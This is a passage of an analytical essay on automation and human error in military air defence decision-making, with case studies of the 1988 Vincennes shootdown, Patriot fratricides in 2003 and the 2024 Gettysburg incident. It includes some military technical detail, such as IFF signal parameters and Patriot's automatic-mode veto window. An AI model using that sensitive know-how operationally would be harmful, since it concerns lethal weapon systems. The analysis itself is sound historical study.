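# How far automation can reduce human error in time-pressured military command and control

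## What operators decide under time pressure, and how they err

Military command and control (C2) is the set of people, procedures and systems by which a commander learns what is happening, decides, and directs forces. Some of the hardest moments come in air defence, where a crew may have minutes or seconds to judge what an approaching aircraft is and whether to fire on it, with more data on the screens than anyone can read and some of it wrong. Since the 1970s, armed forces have used decision aids, software that filters, classifies, ranks or recommends while a person keeps the formal decision. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, describe the development from early aids, which relied on intricate decision trees, to current ones, which learn patterns from large volumes of data.

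Decision aids are meant to reduce human error, but they may not, because they also change the crew's job. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) write in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". An operator who used to identify a radar contact now checks the software's identification, and can make mistakes in checking it. It is therefore an open question whether an aid reduces the number of errors or changes their kind when operators face more information and decisions than they can handle.

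### From detection to firing

A warship fights from its combat information centre (CIC), a room full of radar and weapons consoles. According to the U.S. Navy's *Division Officer Training*, an undated information sheet for junior officers, the CIC crew collects, processes, displays, evaluates and passes on information. Radar operators detect and follow contacts. An identification operator tries to identify them, and an electronic warfare supervisor reports any threatening radar emissions. A ship's weapons coordinator passes firing orders to the missile and gun teams. The tactical action officer represents the captain in defending the ship and usually has authority to release weapons. Titles vary with the ship, but the U.S. Navy's *Navy Enlisted Occupational Standard for Operations Specialist (OS)* (2026) still includes interpreting radar pictures and making recommendations to senior leaders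 in sailors' work.

The equipment in a ship's combat information center (CIC) adds to operators' workload. In *Air Threat Assessment* (2002), Liebhaber and Feher counted more than 20 consoles in a typical CIC, with up to eight different interface formats, and found that crews still wrote critical data on a whiteboard or notepad.

The crew sees tracks on the consoles. A track is the system's running record of one detected object's position, speed, height and assumed identity. This record can break. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1993), a study for the US Congress, described how a surveillance radar may stop distinguishing between two aircraft that fly close together, or lose an aircraft behind mountains and then pick up an echo with no history attached. One aircraft may also have two track numbers, one after the other.

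Once a track exists, the crew tries to identify it and judges how threatening it is. The crew then checks that judgement against the rules of engagement, the commander's orders on when force is allowed, and either picks a weapon and fires, or holds fire and keeps watching. Each step takes time, during which the aircraft may be getting closer.

Operators' decisions depend heavily on identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query to which a friendly aircraft's transponder should give a recognised reply. The querying antenna points along the radar beam, so the crew knows which aircraft it is querying. In the encrypted mode that the Office of Technology Assessment described, the query goes out at 1.03 gigahertz as four timing pulses and up to 32 coded pulses. A transponder that recognises the code replies with three pulses at 1.09 gigahertz; otherwise it does not reply.

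A valid reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply proves little. The aircraft may be hostile, or it may be an airliner without the military codes, an ally without the equipment, or a friend whose transponder has failed. Several pilots told the Office that over Vietnam they switched their transponders off when they entered enemy airspace because they feared a query would reveal their presence.

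A newer version, Mode 5, includes a last query just before weapon release, which should trigger a reply even from a transponder on standby. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, a fiscal 2014 report from the Pentagon's operational test office, found that neither Patriot (the Army's air defence missile system) nor Aegis (the Navy's shipboard one) could yet make full use of that query. In the joint exercise on which the report was based, Aegis could not come online at the scheduled start because the published procedure for initialising its interrogator was wrong.

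### When arrivals outrun the crew

This example uses invented but plausible numbers to show how a crew falls behind. An operator who needs 2 minutes per track can handle 30 an hour. If 40 arrive each hour, the backlog grows by 10 an hour, and after three hours a new track waits behind an hour of work. If an aid proposes an identity for each track and the operator only has to check it, which takes 90 seconds, capacity rises to 40 an hour. That matches the arrival rate but leaves no margin.

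Delays are worse than the average workload suggests, because aircraft arrive at uneven intervals and an operator cannot save idle time from a quiet spell for the next rush. In the standard queueing model for a single server, with random arrivals and varying service times, the average wait before a check begins is λ/(μ(μ − λ)) hours, where λ is the number of arrivals per hour and μ is the number of checks the operator can complete per hour. With λ at 40, the wait grows without limit as μ falls towards 40, so near that point a few seconds more or less per check makes a large difference. An 80-second check (μ = 45) gives an average wait of almost 11 minutes, in which an aircraft at 480 knots covers about 85 nautical miles. A one-minute check (μ = 60) cuts the wait to 2 minutes.

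Simulations with people also show a limit on how much an operator can supervise, even with no manual control to perform. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, describe an experiment in which people supervised several Tomahawk cruise missiles at once without flying them manually. Performance was significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, at both slow and fast tempos, and air traffic control studies found a similar drop beyond 16 aircraft. Cummings and colleagues caution that the results are narrow, and the figure of 16 should not be applied to a CIC.

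Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, expect operators with a growing backlog to approve recommendations in bundles, defer to the machine without proper scrutiny, or change the system's settings without permission so that more cases go through automatically. This is a forecast in an opinion essay, but they quote a user of Lavender, a system that Israel has reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza, who recalled spending 20 seconds on each target. At that pace an operator gets through 180 cases an hour, which clears the backlog but removes most of the reason for having a person check.

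### Two ways to be wrong about a target

A crew can err by firing on something it should not have attacked (a false engagement) or by failing to act against something that was attacking (a missed threat). The US Navy made both errors in the late 1980s. The crew of the frigate USS Stark failed to identify a threat, and the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988. Liebhaber and Feher say these two incidents are why decision support became a priority for the fleet.

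A small model shows how much reducing one of the two errors increases the other. It has 1,000 tracks, 950 harmless and 50 hostile, and combines all the evidence on each track into one threat score. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around an average of 0 for harmless aircraft and 2 for hostile ones. The crew fires on every track that scores above a threshold. The last column shows the results with better evidence, which raises the hostile average to 3.

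| Crew fires above a score of | False engagements | Missed threats (hostile average 2) | Missed threats (hostile average 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 151 | 8 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 63 | 15 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 22 | 25 | 8 |

With the weaker evidence, raising the threshold from 1.0 to 2.0 spares 129 harmless aircraft but lets 17 more attackers through. Changing the threshold alone cannot reduce both kinds of error, but better evidence can. With it, a crew that previously fired above 1.5 can raise its threshold to 2.0 and cut false engagements from 63 to 22 and missed threats from 15 to 8.

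When harmless aircraft far outnumber hostile ones in the model and the crew has the weaker evidence, 22 of the 47 aircraft it fires on are harmless, even at the strictest threshold. The Office of Technology Assessment similarly argued that in wars where the United States dominates the air, any unidentified aircraft is likely to be friendly, so a missing IFF reply would probably not justify firing.

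Patriot batteries in the 1991 Gulf War operated at one extreme, with standing orders not to fire on aircraft. There was no ground-to-air friendly fire, despite numerous violations of Army air defence areas, and Patriot played essentially no role in defence against aircraft. A force facing serious air attack could not accept such an order. It also could not ignore the risk of firing on its own side, since friendly fire of all kinds caused 35 of the 148 American combat deaths in that war, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There*.

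Waiting for better evidence is also risky. In DVIDS's *Fixes Touted to Combat Friendly Fire Casualties* (1999), a US military news story, an Army officer who managed a combat identification programme explained that weapons kill at a greater range than crews can identify a target, and that whoever waits to be sure has lost the advantage. How sure a crew must be before firing is therefore a command decision. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, left it to field commanders to set their rules of engagement according to the situation.

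A decision aid that only makes crews quicker or slower to fire moves them up or down the table, reducing one error while increasing the other. To reduce both, an aid has to supply evidence that the crew lacked or would have overlooked. Some error would remain even then, because radar can measure an aircraft's height but not its pilot's intent. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) classes the enemy's next move among the uncertainties that no system can fully remove.

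### Slips, mistakes and narrowed attention

False engagements and missed threats are outcomes, and the design of an aid also depends on how the operator reached them. A slip is a wrong action taken with the right intention, such as selecting the track next to the intended one. In a mistake, the operator misunderstands the situation, as when they take an off-course airliner for an attacker and then follow every procedure correctly. Software can catch many slips with a simple cross-check, such as a warning that the selected track has just given a friendly reply. Mistakes are harder to catch because the operator doesn't notice anything wrong.

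Mistakes are failures of situation awareness, which is knowing what is present, what it means and what it is likely to do next. Each part depends on the one before, so an operator who misses an altitude change will probably misread the aircraft's purpose, and will then predict the wrong next move.

Stress makes this worse by narrowing attention. People under pressure tend to consult fewer sources and stay with the explanation they already have. Cummings and colleagues cite the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, in which hundreds of alarms went off in a very short time. The operators coped by concentrating on several wrong hypotheses and ignoring some of the information that did not fit.

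Experienced naval crews show a milder form of the same habit. Liebhaber and Feher summarise studies of US Navy personnel with an average of three and a half years at sea in air defence roles. Of 18 available cues, they typically used 6 to 13. Six carried the most weight:

- the track's country of origin
- its IFF response
- intelligence reports
- its altitude
- its distance from a commercial air route
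- its radar emissions

Participants appeared to form an early idea of the type of aircraft and then compare each cue with what that type should do. When the data conflicted, the researchers found no evidence that anyone switched to a different type. In about 36% of such cases, the participant explained the odd reading in a way that fit the first idea. But one surprising value among the six main cues was often enough to change the threat rating.

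Liebhaber and Feher proposed a display to counter this. It lists every cue, with bars on one side for evidence that raises the threat rating and on the other for evidence that lowers it. An algorithm modelled on the officers' reasoning produces the rating, and its ratings correlated at 0.71 with those of 17 experienced participants. That correlation shows how closely the algorithm agrees with experts, but not whether it is right about the aircraft. An algorithm built on expert judgement will apply it consistently at any hour and under any workload, but it may also reproduce the experts' blind spots.

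### What the machine can take over

Parasuraman and colleagues divided the work a machine can do into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing a course, and acting. Designers can automate each to a different degree. A radar that automatically queries every new track is gathering information. Analysis includes rating threats and data fusion, which combines reports from several sources into one estimate of what is there. Choosing a course includes ranking targets and using the AI planning tools that the US Air Force has been trying out. Patriot can automate action to two different degrees. In semi-automatic mode an operator must approve each launch, while in automatic mode the operator has roughly 15 seconds to veto one.

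More automation in a function usually means less work for the operator and less knowledge of how the result was reached. Cummings and colleagues report preliminary trials of two displays for matching missiles to missions. Military users generally agreed that the detailed display, which the software filtered only lightly, caused too much work. The graphical display, backed by a search algorithm, left them without enough detail to understand the problem fully. These are opinions from early trials, but they reflect a real dilemma, because the details an aid leaves out to save time may be the ones an operator needs to notice its error.

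Operators can trust automation too much or too little. Automation bias is following an automated output, or failing to look beyond it, when other available evidence contradicts it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advises military users to watch for it especially in stressful situations. Algorithm aversion is rejecting automated advice that is better than one's own judgement, often after seeing it err. Either error can lead an operator to fire on a friend or let an attacker in. For example, an operator with automation bias may fire on a friend wrongly labelled "hostile" or let in an attacker wrongly labelled "friendly".

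Suppose an aid correctly labels 95 tracks in 100 as hostile or harmless, the operator alone correctly labels 85, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 18 or 19 tracks, with the aid right on about 14 of these and the operator on about 4. An operator who always follows the aid will make 5 errors, and one who always overrules it will make 15. An operator who could tell who was right in each disagreement would make fewer than one. Assuming independence is generous, because one corrupted track can feed both the software and the operator's screen. Both are then likely to make the same error, so there is no disagreement to alert the operator.

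## Investigations of Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot in 2003

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar. Investigators of the Airbus and Tornado losses could compare witnesses' accounts with recorded data. They found that the Vincennes crew had misread data that the ship's systems recorded correctly, whereas the Patriot crew had accepted their system's wrong classification of the Tornado as a missile.

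### Seven minutes on Vincennes

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the American inquiry, published as the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). His team had data tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system, which recorded the aircraft's position, height, speed and IFF replies second by second, and the buttons that many of the operators pressed. Detection and impact were 7 minutes and 8 seconds apart.

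| Time (GMT) | Distance (nautical miles) | Recorded height (feet) | Events on Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 | Radar detects the aircraft over the runway at Bandar Abbas |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | The identification operator reports a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship tells the task force commander that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; one officer suggests it may be an airliner |
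| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 | The captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | Soon afterwards, an operator starts reporting that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:05 | about 12 | about 12,400 | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 | 12,950 | Two missiles leave the ship |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 | The missiles hit |

Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off. The ship had opened fire at 06:43, about four minutes earlier. One of its guns then jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots so the other could fire, which threw books and loose equipment off the desks in the CIC. Captain Will Rogers considered the boats the most immediate threat, so he kept his display on them and relied on spoken reports about the aircraft. He decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat.

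Rogers had also changed who checked those reports. He had moved his best air defence officer to a seat beside him, to advise him and to report to the task force by radio. A less experienced officer, who had not finished qualifying for the post, took over as the ship's air defence coordinator. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote in his endorsement of the inquiry that the change removed a second check on what the console operators reported.

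The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of one over the Fourth of July weekend, and Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas about a week earlier. Iranian fighters had also flown during a battle with US ships in April. On the morning of the shootdown, an Iranian patrol aircraft to the west was flying as though it were gathering targeting data for other forces.

### The false military reply

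The F-14 report came from an error in reading IFF. The identification operator's unit read replies only from a limited area, which stayed in place until he moved it by hand. He selected the airliner's track at take-off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The track's symbol moved towards the ship while the unit kept reading replies from the airfield.

The operator then saw a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with the code 1100, which the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The operator attributed the reply to the airliner and announced an F-14. According to Fogarty, a military aircraft on the ground could have produced it, and atmospheric conditions that day could carry radio signals unusually far. Aegis never attached the reply to the airliner's track. Its tapes show only one code from the airliner, 6760 in Mode III, which both civil and military aircraft use.

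According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the air defence coordinator had a sailor check the published flight schedule, but the sailor found no matching flight. The room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, and the flight was late. The coordinator also knew that Iranian military aircraft transmitted in both modes, so the civilian code did not contradict the F-14 report.

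The airliner did not answer repeated radio warnings, and the crew took its silence as another sign of hostility. In the US Department of Defense report, Fogarty writes that the pilot was busy climbing and talking to air traffic control, and was probably not listening to the distress frequency. If he was listening, the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for.

### Why the crew reported a descent

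The airliner climbed steadily until the missiles hit it, but the ship's report after the engagement put it at 7,800 feet and descending, with a speed of 445 knots. The tapes show it at 12,950 feet and 385 knots when the ship fired. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounted how Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had first told the public that the aircraft was diving and outside its air corridor.

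The reports of a descent came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, an operator who followed the air picture. He called out updates on an internal voice circuit whenever he found a gap, because he feared the officers would forget the aircraft during the fight with the boats. The captain's adviser passed these reports on without checking the altitude on his own console, which would have shown that the aircraft was climbing.

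Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain why the testimony differed from the tapes. They proposed scenario fulfilment, in which someone convinced of a scenario unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. On this account, the coordinator believed an F-14 was ignoring warnings and closing in to attack, so he perceived the dive he expected and reported a descent that his display never showed. Liebhaber and Feher found a less extreme effect in experienced naval crews, who explained away odd readings that their displays did show. The two specialists arrived after the hearing had closed, and Fogarty wrote only that distortion of this kind "may have played a major role".

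Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the coordinator may have called out only the range, or swapped range and height when he read his console. The aircraft's range fell from 15 to 9 nautical miles while he was reporting, so a listener who took those numbers for thousands of feet would have heard a steady descent. Another supervisor remembered a height of 7,800 feet at a range of six miles, but that was the aircraft's true height 33 seconds after the missiles hit, as it fell towards the sea.

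The crew may also have confused track numbers. Vincennes first reported the airliner over the data link as track 4474, but the system then adopted 4131, the number that the frigate USS Sides had given the airliner. Minutes later, a British warship used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. An operator on Vincennes selected 4474 for five seconds and would have seen a speed of 448 knots, close to the 445 knots in the crew's report. Fogarty found that the link never carried two aircraft under one number at the same time, and he ruled out a crossover of tracks. But an operator could still have called up the old number and read the wrong aircraft's data.

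The surviving records are not enough to establish which explanation is right. Investigators could not recover what Rogers, his adviser or the tactical action officer did at their consoles. Fogarty's list of the circuits the ship was recording does not include the internal circuit the coordinator spoke on, so the evidence of what he said comes mostly from memory.

Senior officers also disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought the report was unlikely to have decided the matter, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked. If Crowe was right, fixing the height error might not have saved the airliner.

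### How far the displays contributed

Aegis "functioned as designed", according to Fogarty's report, but its design made altitude easy to miss. The four large screens that the senior officers used could not show it in real time. An officer had to read it as a number on a console and compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Before the findings came out, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* had reported from leaks that the fault lay with the sailors and not with Aegis.

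Crowe visited a mock-up of the CIC and recommended more work on the displays. He wanted the crucial data separated from the rest and shown on the large screen, with an indication of whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. Fogarty asked the Navy to consider showing height on the large screen and to find a way to make the IFF reading area follow the selected track. The air defence coordinator also had trouble with the weapon controls, repeatedly pressing buttons out of sequence and getting a prompt to select a weapon.

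These are plausible defects, but an investigation cannot test whether a better display would have changed the outcome. The Navy took up that question in a research programme on decisions under stress. The closest comparison from the day is with Sides, a ship about 18 miles away that was tracking the same aircraft. One officer aboard judged that it was not a threat, and another crew member thought it was a pilgrim flight to Mecca. But unlike Vincennes, Sides was not fighting gunboats, and the aircraft was not heading towards it. Because of these differences, comparing the two crews' judgments cannot show how much the displays mattered.

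### How Patriot mistook a Tornado for a missile

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile destroyed it and killed both crew. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF board of inquiry. The battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions, coming directly towards it. The Patriot crew believed their own position was under attack.

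Patriot's software identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world. The Tornado met these criteria when it began its descent. The board said the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

IFF should have prevented the mistake in two ways, but neither worked. All coalition aircraft used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board thought this might explain the missing codes.

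The Tornado's encrypted Mode 4 identification friend or foe (IFF) failed. The battery's interrogator worked, but investigators found no firm evidence that the aircraft responded to any query during its mission. They thought the most likely cause was a power failure in the IFF. Some such failures did not trigger a cockpit warning, in which case the crew would not have known to follow the procedure for returning without IFF. Ground staff had tested the system before engine start and found it working.

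The missing IFF reply helped the software classify the Tornado as a missile. The crew's own IFF query then seemed to confirm the classification, but it relied on the same faulty evidence. A wider view of the airspace from headquarters would have been a better check, and the board thought it would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, gives three minutes from classification to destruction. Both are far longer than the 15 seconds allowed for a veto in Patriot's automatic mode. Cummings and colleagues write that crews usually left the system in automatic mode and that problems in this mode were believed to have caused the friendly fire. The British summary, however, describes a crew that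 classified the target, queried it and launched. If that is accurate, having a person approve the launch did not prevent the error.

### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Two days after the Tornado was lost, an F-16 pilot received a warning that a hostile radar was targeting him and fired a missile at it in self-defence. The radar belonged to a Patriot battery. This time it was the pilot who accepted a wrong machine classification, although he may have been more inclined to accept it because the battery really was aiming at him.

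On 2 April, another battery shot down an F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. According to The Register (2004), he was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Cummings and colleagues report that Patriot radars operating close together could show false targets. Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* traces White's death to a false track of this kind, which looked like an incoming ballistic missile. Headquarters told the battery to bring its launchers to ready, meaning only that it should prepare, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready. In Scharre's account, the crew misjudged what the system would do next and did not knowingly approve the shot.

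### Training and unexamined reliance

The British board found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats but included little on Iraq's actual weapons or on recognising false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But a crew that waited under attack from a real anti-radiation missile might have lost its radar or been killed.

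The American inquiry put more weight on the British aircraft. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed transponder. It found no negligence and concluded that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British board listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, along with the classification criteria, the rules of engagement and the training. If the Patriot crew followed the rules and still killed two allies, the rules and the training need as much scrutiny as the transponder.

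FlightGlobal called the crew newly trained, while the Ministry of Defence called them fully trained. Both may be true, since someone can complete a course without seeing the system make this kind of error. The US Army's review, which Cummings and colleagues cite, acknowledged that there was no standard for Patriot training and that operators commonly lost awareness of air tracks. It described soldiers as "100% reliant" on the system.

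The Defense Science Board reached a similar view in its 2005 report on Patriot's performance in Iraq. It found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in earlier exercises, and that a battery could be very much alone on the battlefield. It also criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation. A heavy missile attack may require crews to trust the software, but Iraq launched only nine ballistic missiles at areas that Patriot defended, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

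Because friendly sorties far outnumbered missile attacks, even a rare classification error mattered a great deal. If the software had mistaken one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms over the campaign alongside the nine real attacks, so almost a third of its warnings would have been wrong.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied the Patriot incidents after a general responsible for air defence training asked why crews had shown so little vigilance and trusted the system so much. In *Patriot Wars*, a 2017 paper for the Center for a New American Security, he traced the problem to how the Army had automated the weapon. Operators now supervised the system instead of carrying out engagements themselves, but the Army had not redesigned their training to match. Crews practised routine drills, which taught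 them to work the system but not to judge when it was wrong. Hawley wanted the Army to reconsider which tasks it left to operators and to train them long enough to become experts.

His argument explains why adding a human approval step may achieve little. Operators can question a classification only if they know how the software reached it, know where it tends to fail and have other evidence to compare it with. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the authority to disagree with the system but little basis for doing so, because they had trained for generic threats and had no direct link to headquarters.

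### Would more automation have prevented the losses?

One reading of Vincennes is that the crew should have relied more on the ship's computers, which were right when the people were wrong. In *Trust in the Machine*, a Naval War College paper, Montgomery (2019) makes a broader case for automation. She argues that policymakers who insist on human judgement assume crews have more time than they now do, and that autonomous systems could improve both self-defence and compliance with the laws of war, provided that people can predict and understand them. She opens with a fictional destroyer sunk by supersonic missiles because its Aegis system was set to wait for permission to fire. The destroyer failed to engage a real threat, whereas the losses in 1988 and 2003 came from false engagements, and automation might affect the two kinds of error differently.

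Whether automation would have reduced human error on Vincennes depends on which function the Navy had automated. Automatically keeping the IFF reading area on the selected track would probably have prevented the false F-14 report. An automatic "ascending" label on the large screen would have contradicted the reports of a descent. Both changes would have given the crew better evidence while leaving the decision to them. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data Aegis recorded.

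Automatic identification might have labelled the airliner an assumed enemy, depending on which rule the software followed. One Aegis rule in force that day labelled aircraft "assumed enemy" if they flew above 55,000 feet at 1,150 knots or more, so it would not have applied to the airliner. But a task force directive required ships to label every track that originated in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Software that followed the directive would have labelled the airliner an assumed enemy as soon as it took off. Crist later promised to correct the directive. Crowe argued that even without the F-14 report, the aircraft would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile" and the captain would have had to treat it the same way.

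Automatic firing would probably have made things worse. Rogers's adviser asked to engage at 20 miles, and Rogers waited because the Vincennes had detected no hostile radar emissions. A system set to fire on an assumed enemy at 20 miles would have shot the airliner down more than a minute sooner.

The software had already misclassified the Tornado, and automating the launch would only have removed the minute in which someone could question that classification. Other kinds of automation would have helped. The commander-in-chief of RAF Strike Command recommended modifying the Tornado's IFF so that every type of failure triggered a cockpit warning, and having a control authority check each aircraft's IFF after take-off. Automatically distributing the Mode 1 codes might also have saved the aircraft, if the battery had had the equipment to receive them. In both cases, automation looks most useful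 where it would have given people evidence they lacked, and most dangerous where it would have acted on an unchecked classification.

### What investigations leave out

These tests rely on hindsight, which makes some cues look more important than they did at the time. A reader who knows that Flight 655 was an airliner notices its steady climb, its civilian code and its position inside an air corridor. The Vincennes crew also had to consider its unscheduled departure from an airfield that fighters used, its course straight towards the ship, the unanswered warnings and its distance of more than three miles from the corridor's centreline. As Crowe pointed out, an attacker could send a civilian code or hide in a corridor. If the aircraft had been an F-14, investigators might have praised Rogers for the same decision on the same evidence.

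Investigators also depend on what evidence survives and who holds it. Fogarty's team did not have the airliner's flight recorder or wreckage, and officers in Rogers's own chain of command reviewed the findings. The Aegis tapes provide a check on the investigation, because their data contradicted the accounts of the Navy's own crew. They show what the system recorded, but not what operators thought when they looked at it.

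The larger gap is that investigations follow disasters, not the occasions when a crew correctly lets an airliner pass. More than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the Gulf area in 1988, and US ships let almost all of them pass. On 2 July, the day before the shootdown, the cruiser USS Halsey warned off a potentially threatening Iranian F-14 without firing. Studying cases like these could show whether successful crews used different cues or displays, or had more time. It could also show how often crews misread an aircraft's altitude and corrected the error in time.

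Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, about one for every 20,000 coalition sorties, although some sorties never came near a battery and others passed several. The Defense Science Board credited Patriot with destroying eight of the nine ballistic missiles it engaged, and probably the ninth. No comparable figures exist for crews who classified every track themselves, so nobody knows how many friendly aircraft they would have shot down in the same campaign, or how many of the nine missiles would have got through.

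## Friendly fire over the Red Sea in 2024 and Kuwait in 2026

On the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two SM-2 surface-to-air missiles at two US Navy F/A-18F fighters that were returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet just after its two crew members ejected, and the other narrowly missed. The cruiser's crew mistook both jets for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that had been attacking ships off Yemen. Some of the data that would have marked the jets as friendly never appeared on the cruiser's screens, and the crew watching them did not know it was missing, whereas the crew of Vincennes had misread data that their ship's systems recorded correctly.

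Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh oversaw the Navy's investigation. His 152-page report came out in December 2025 with heavy redactions, so the public record of the night consists of the unredacted passages and what officials told reporters.

### From the first strike to the second missile

The Truman's jets took off at about 5 p.m. GMT to strike targets in Yemen, according to an Air Force Times timeline based on the investigation. From about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m., the ships were without Link 16, the data network over which ships and aircraft automatically exchange positions and identities. The Houthis retaliated sooner than the crew expected. A US official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* said the strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, and that more drones were reported in the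 air. Commanders switched some of the strike jets to defending the ships. Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded Gettysburg, told investigators that this surprised him, and he called his superiors to voice concern.

The defending jets then received orders to return to the carrier. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) lists what else was happening. A new watch was taking over in Gettysburg's CIC. A helicopter was landing on the cruiser, which reduced the coverage of its main air-search radar. The ship's IFF system malfunctioned, and so did the radar on the E-2D Hawkeye, the early-warning aircraft overhead. People on Gettysburg believed every friendly aircraft had already landed, and the two jets appeared on their screens as "unknown".

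Gettysburg fired both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. The first jet, which was carrying fuel for other aircraft, was on its approach to the carrier. Its crew watched the missile leave the cruiser and assumed it was meant for a drone, until it changed course towards them. The second jet had recently refuelled from the first and was about a minute behind it. Its pilot lit the afterburners and held off ejecting, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet.

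The news agency AP reported that the ship stopped the second missile shortly before impact, but the jet's crew told investigators that they saw the missile's motor burn out, felt the aircraft shake as it went by and watched it explode in the water. If the ship did stop the missile, someone on board had recognised the mistake within seconds. The crew's account is more detailed, and it fits the slow reaction elsewhere in the strike group.

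At 11:25, the strike group's legal officer noticed friendly tracks where others had identified an anti-ship missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, the battle watch captain, who was running the watch for the strike group's admiral, gave no order to hold or cease fire. Other people called for a ceasefire, but the cruiser's crew ignored those calls or did not hear them, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

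Gettysburg also tracked a third friendly aircraft as a target but did not fire at it, although the same crew with the same equipment had just fired on two others. The crew may have understood the radio calls by then, or the third jet may have looked different on the screen. The reason matters because the first explanation would call for changes to communications and the second for changes to displays.

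### IFF faults that the watch did not know about

Gettysburg's IFF had been unreliable for weeks. Sailors told investigators about intermittent faults in which old replies stayed on the display, Mode 5 replies did not appear, and the system failed to match IFF data with tracks from a network that pools radar data from several ships. Link 16 had also been dropping out in the days and hours before the shootdown. Business Insider reported that early in the deployment the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the ship's core interoperability system, with problems in identification, shared tracking and weapons coordination. TWZ reported that the people on watch when the ship fired did not know the IFF was not working.

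Because the crew did not know about the fault, they could be too confident that a contact was hostile when no reply appeared. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a crew thinks a contact is equally likely to be hostile or friendly, working equipment gets a reply from 98 friendly aircraft in 100, and hostile contacts never reply. If no reply appears, the chance that the contact is hostile rises from 50% to 98%. If a fault loses half of the replies, the chance rises to only 66%, so about one such contact in three is friendly. A crew that does not know about the fault would still put the chance at 98%.

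Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three cruisers with the same Aegis combat system, gave a more detailed account of the faults in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote it months before the Navy released its report and relied on unnamed sources. He wrote that the ship's software sometimes held back three kinds of message: Mode 5 replies, the position reports that friendly aircraft send over Link 16, and electronic warfare reports. The Navy, he wrote, had not told the crew about these faults. The investigation later confirmed problems with the first two kinds, but the rest of his account remains unverified.

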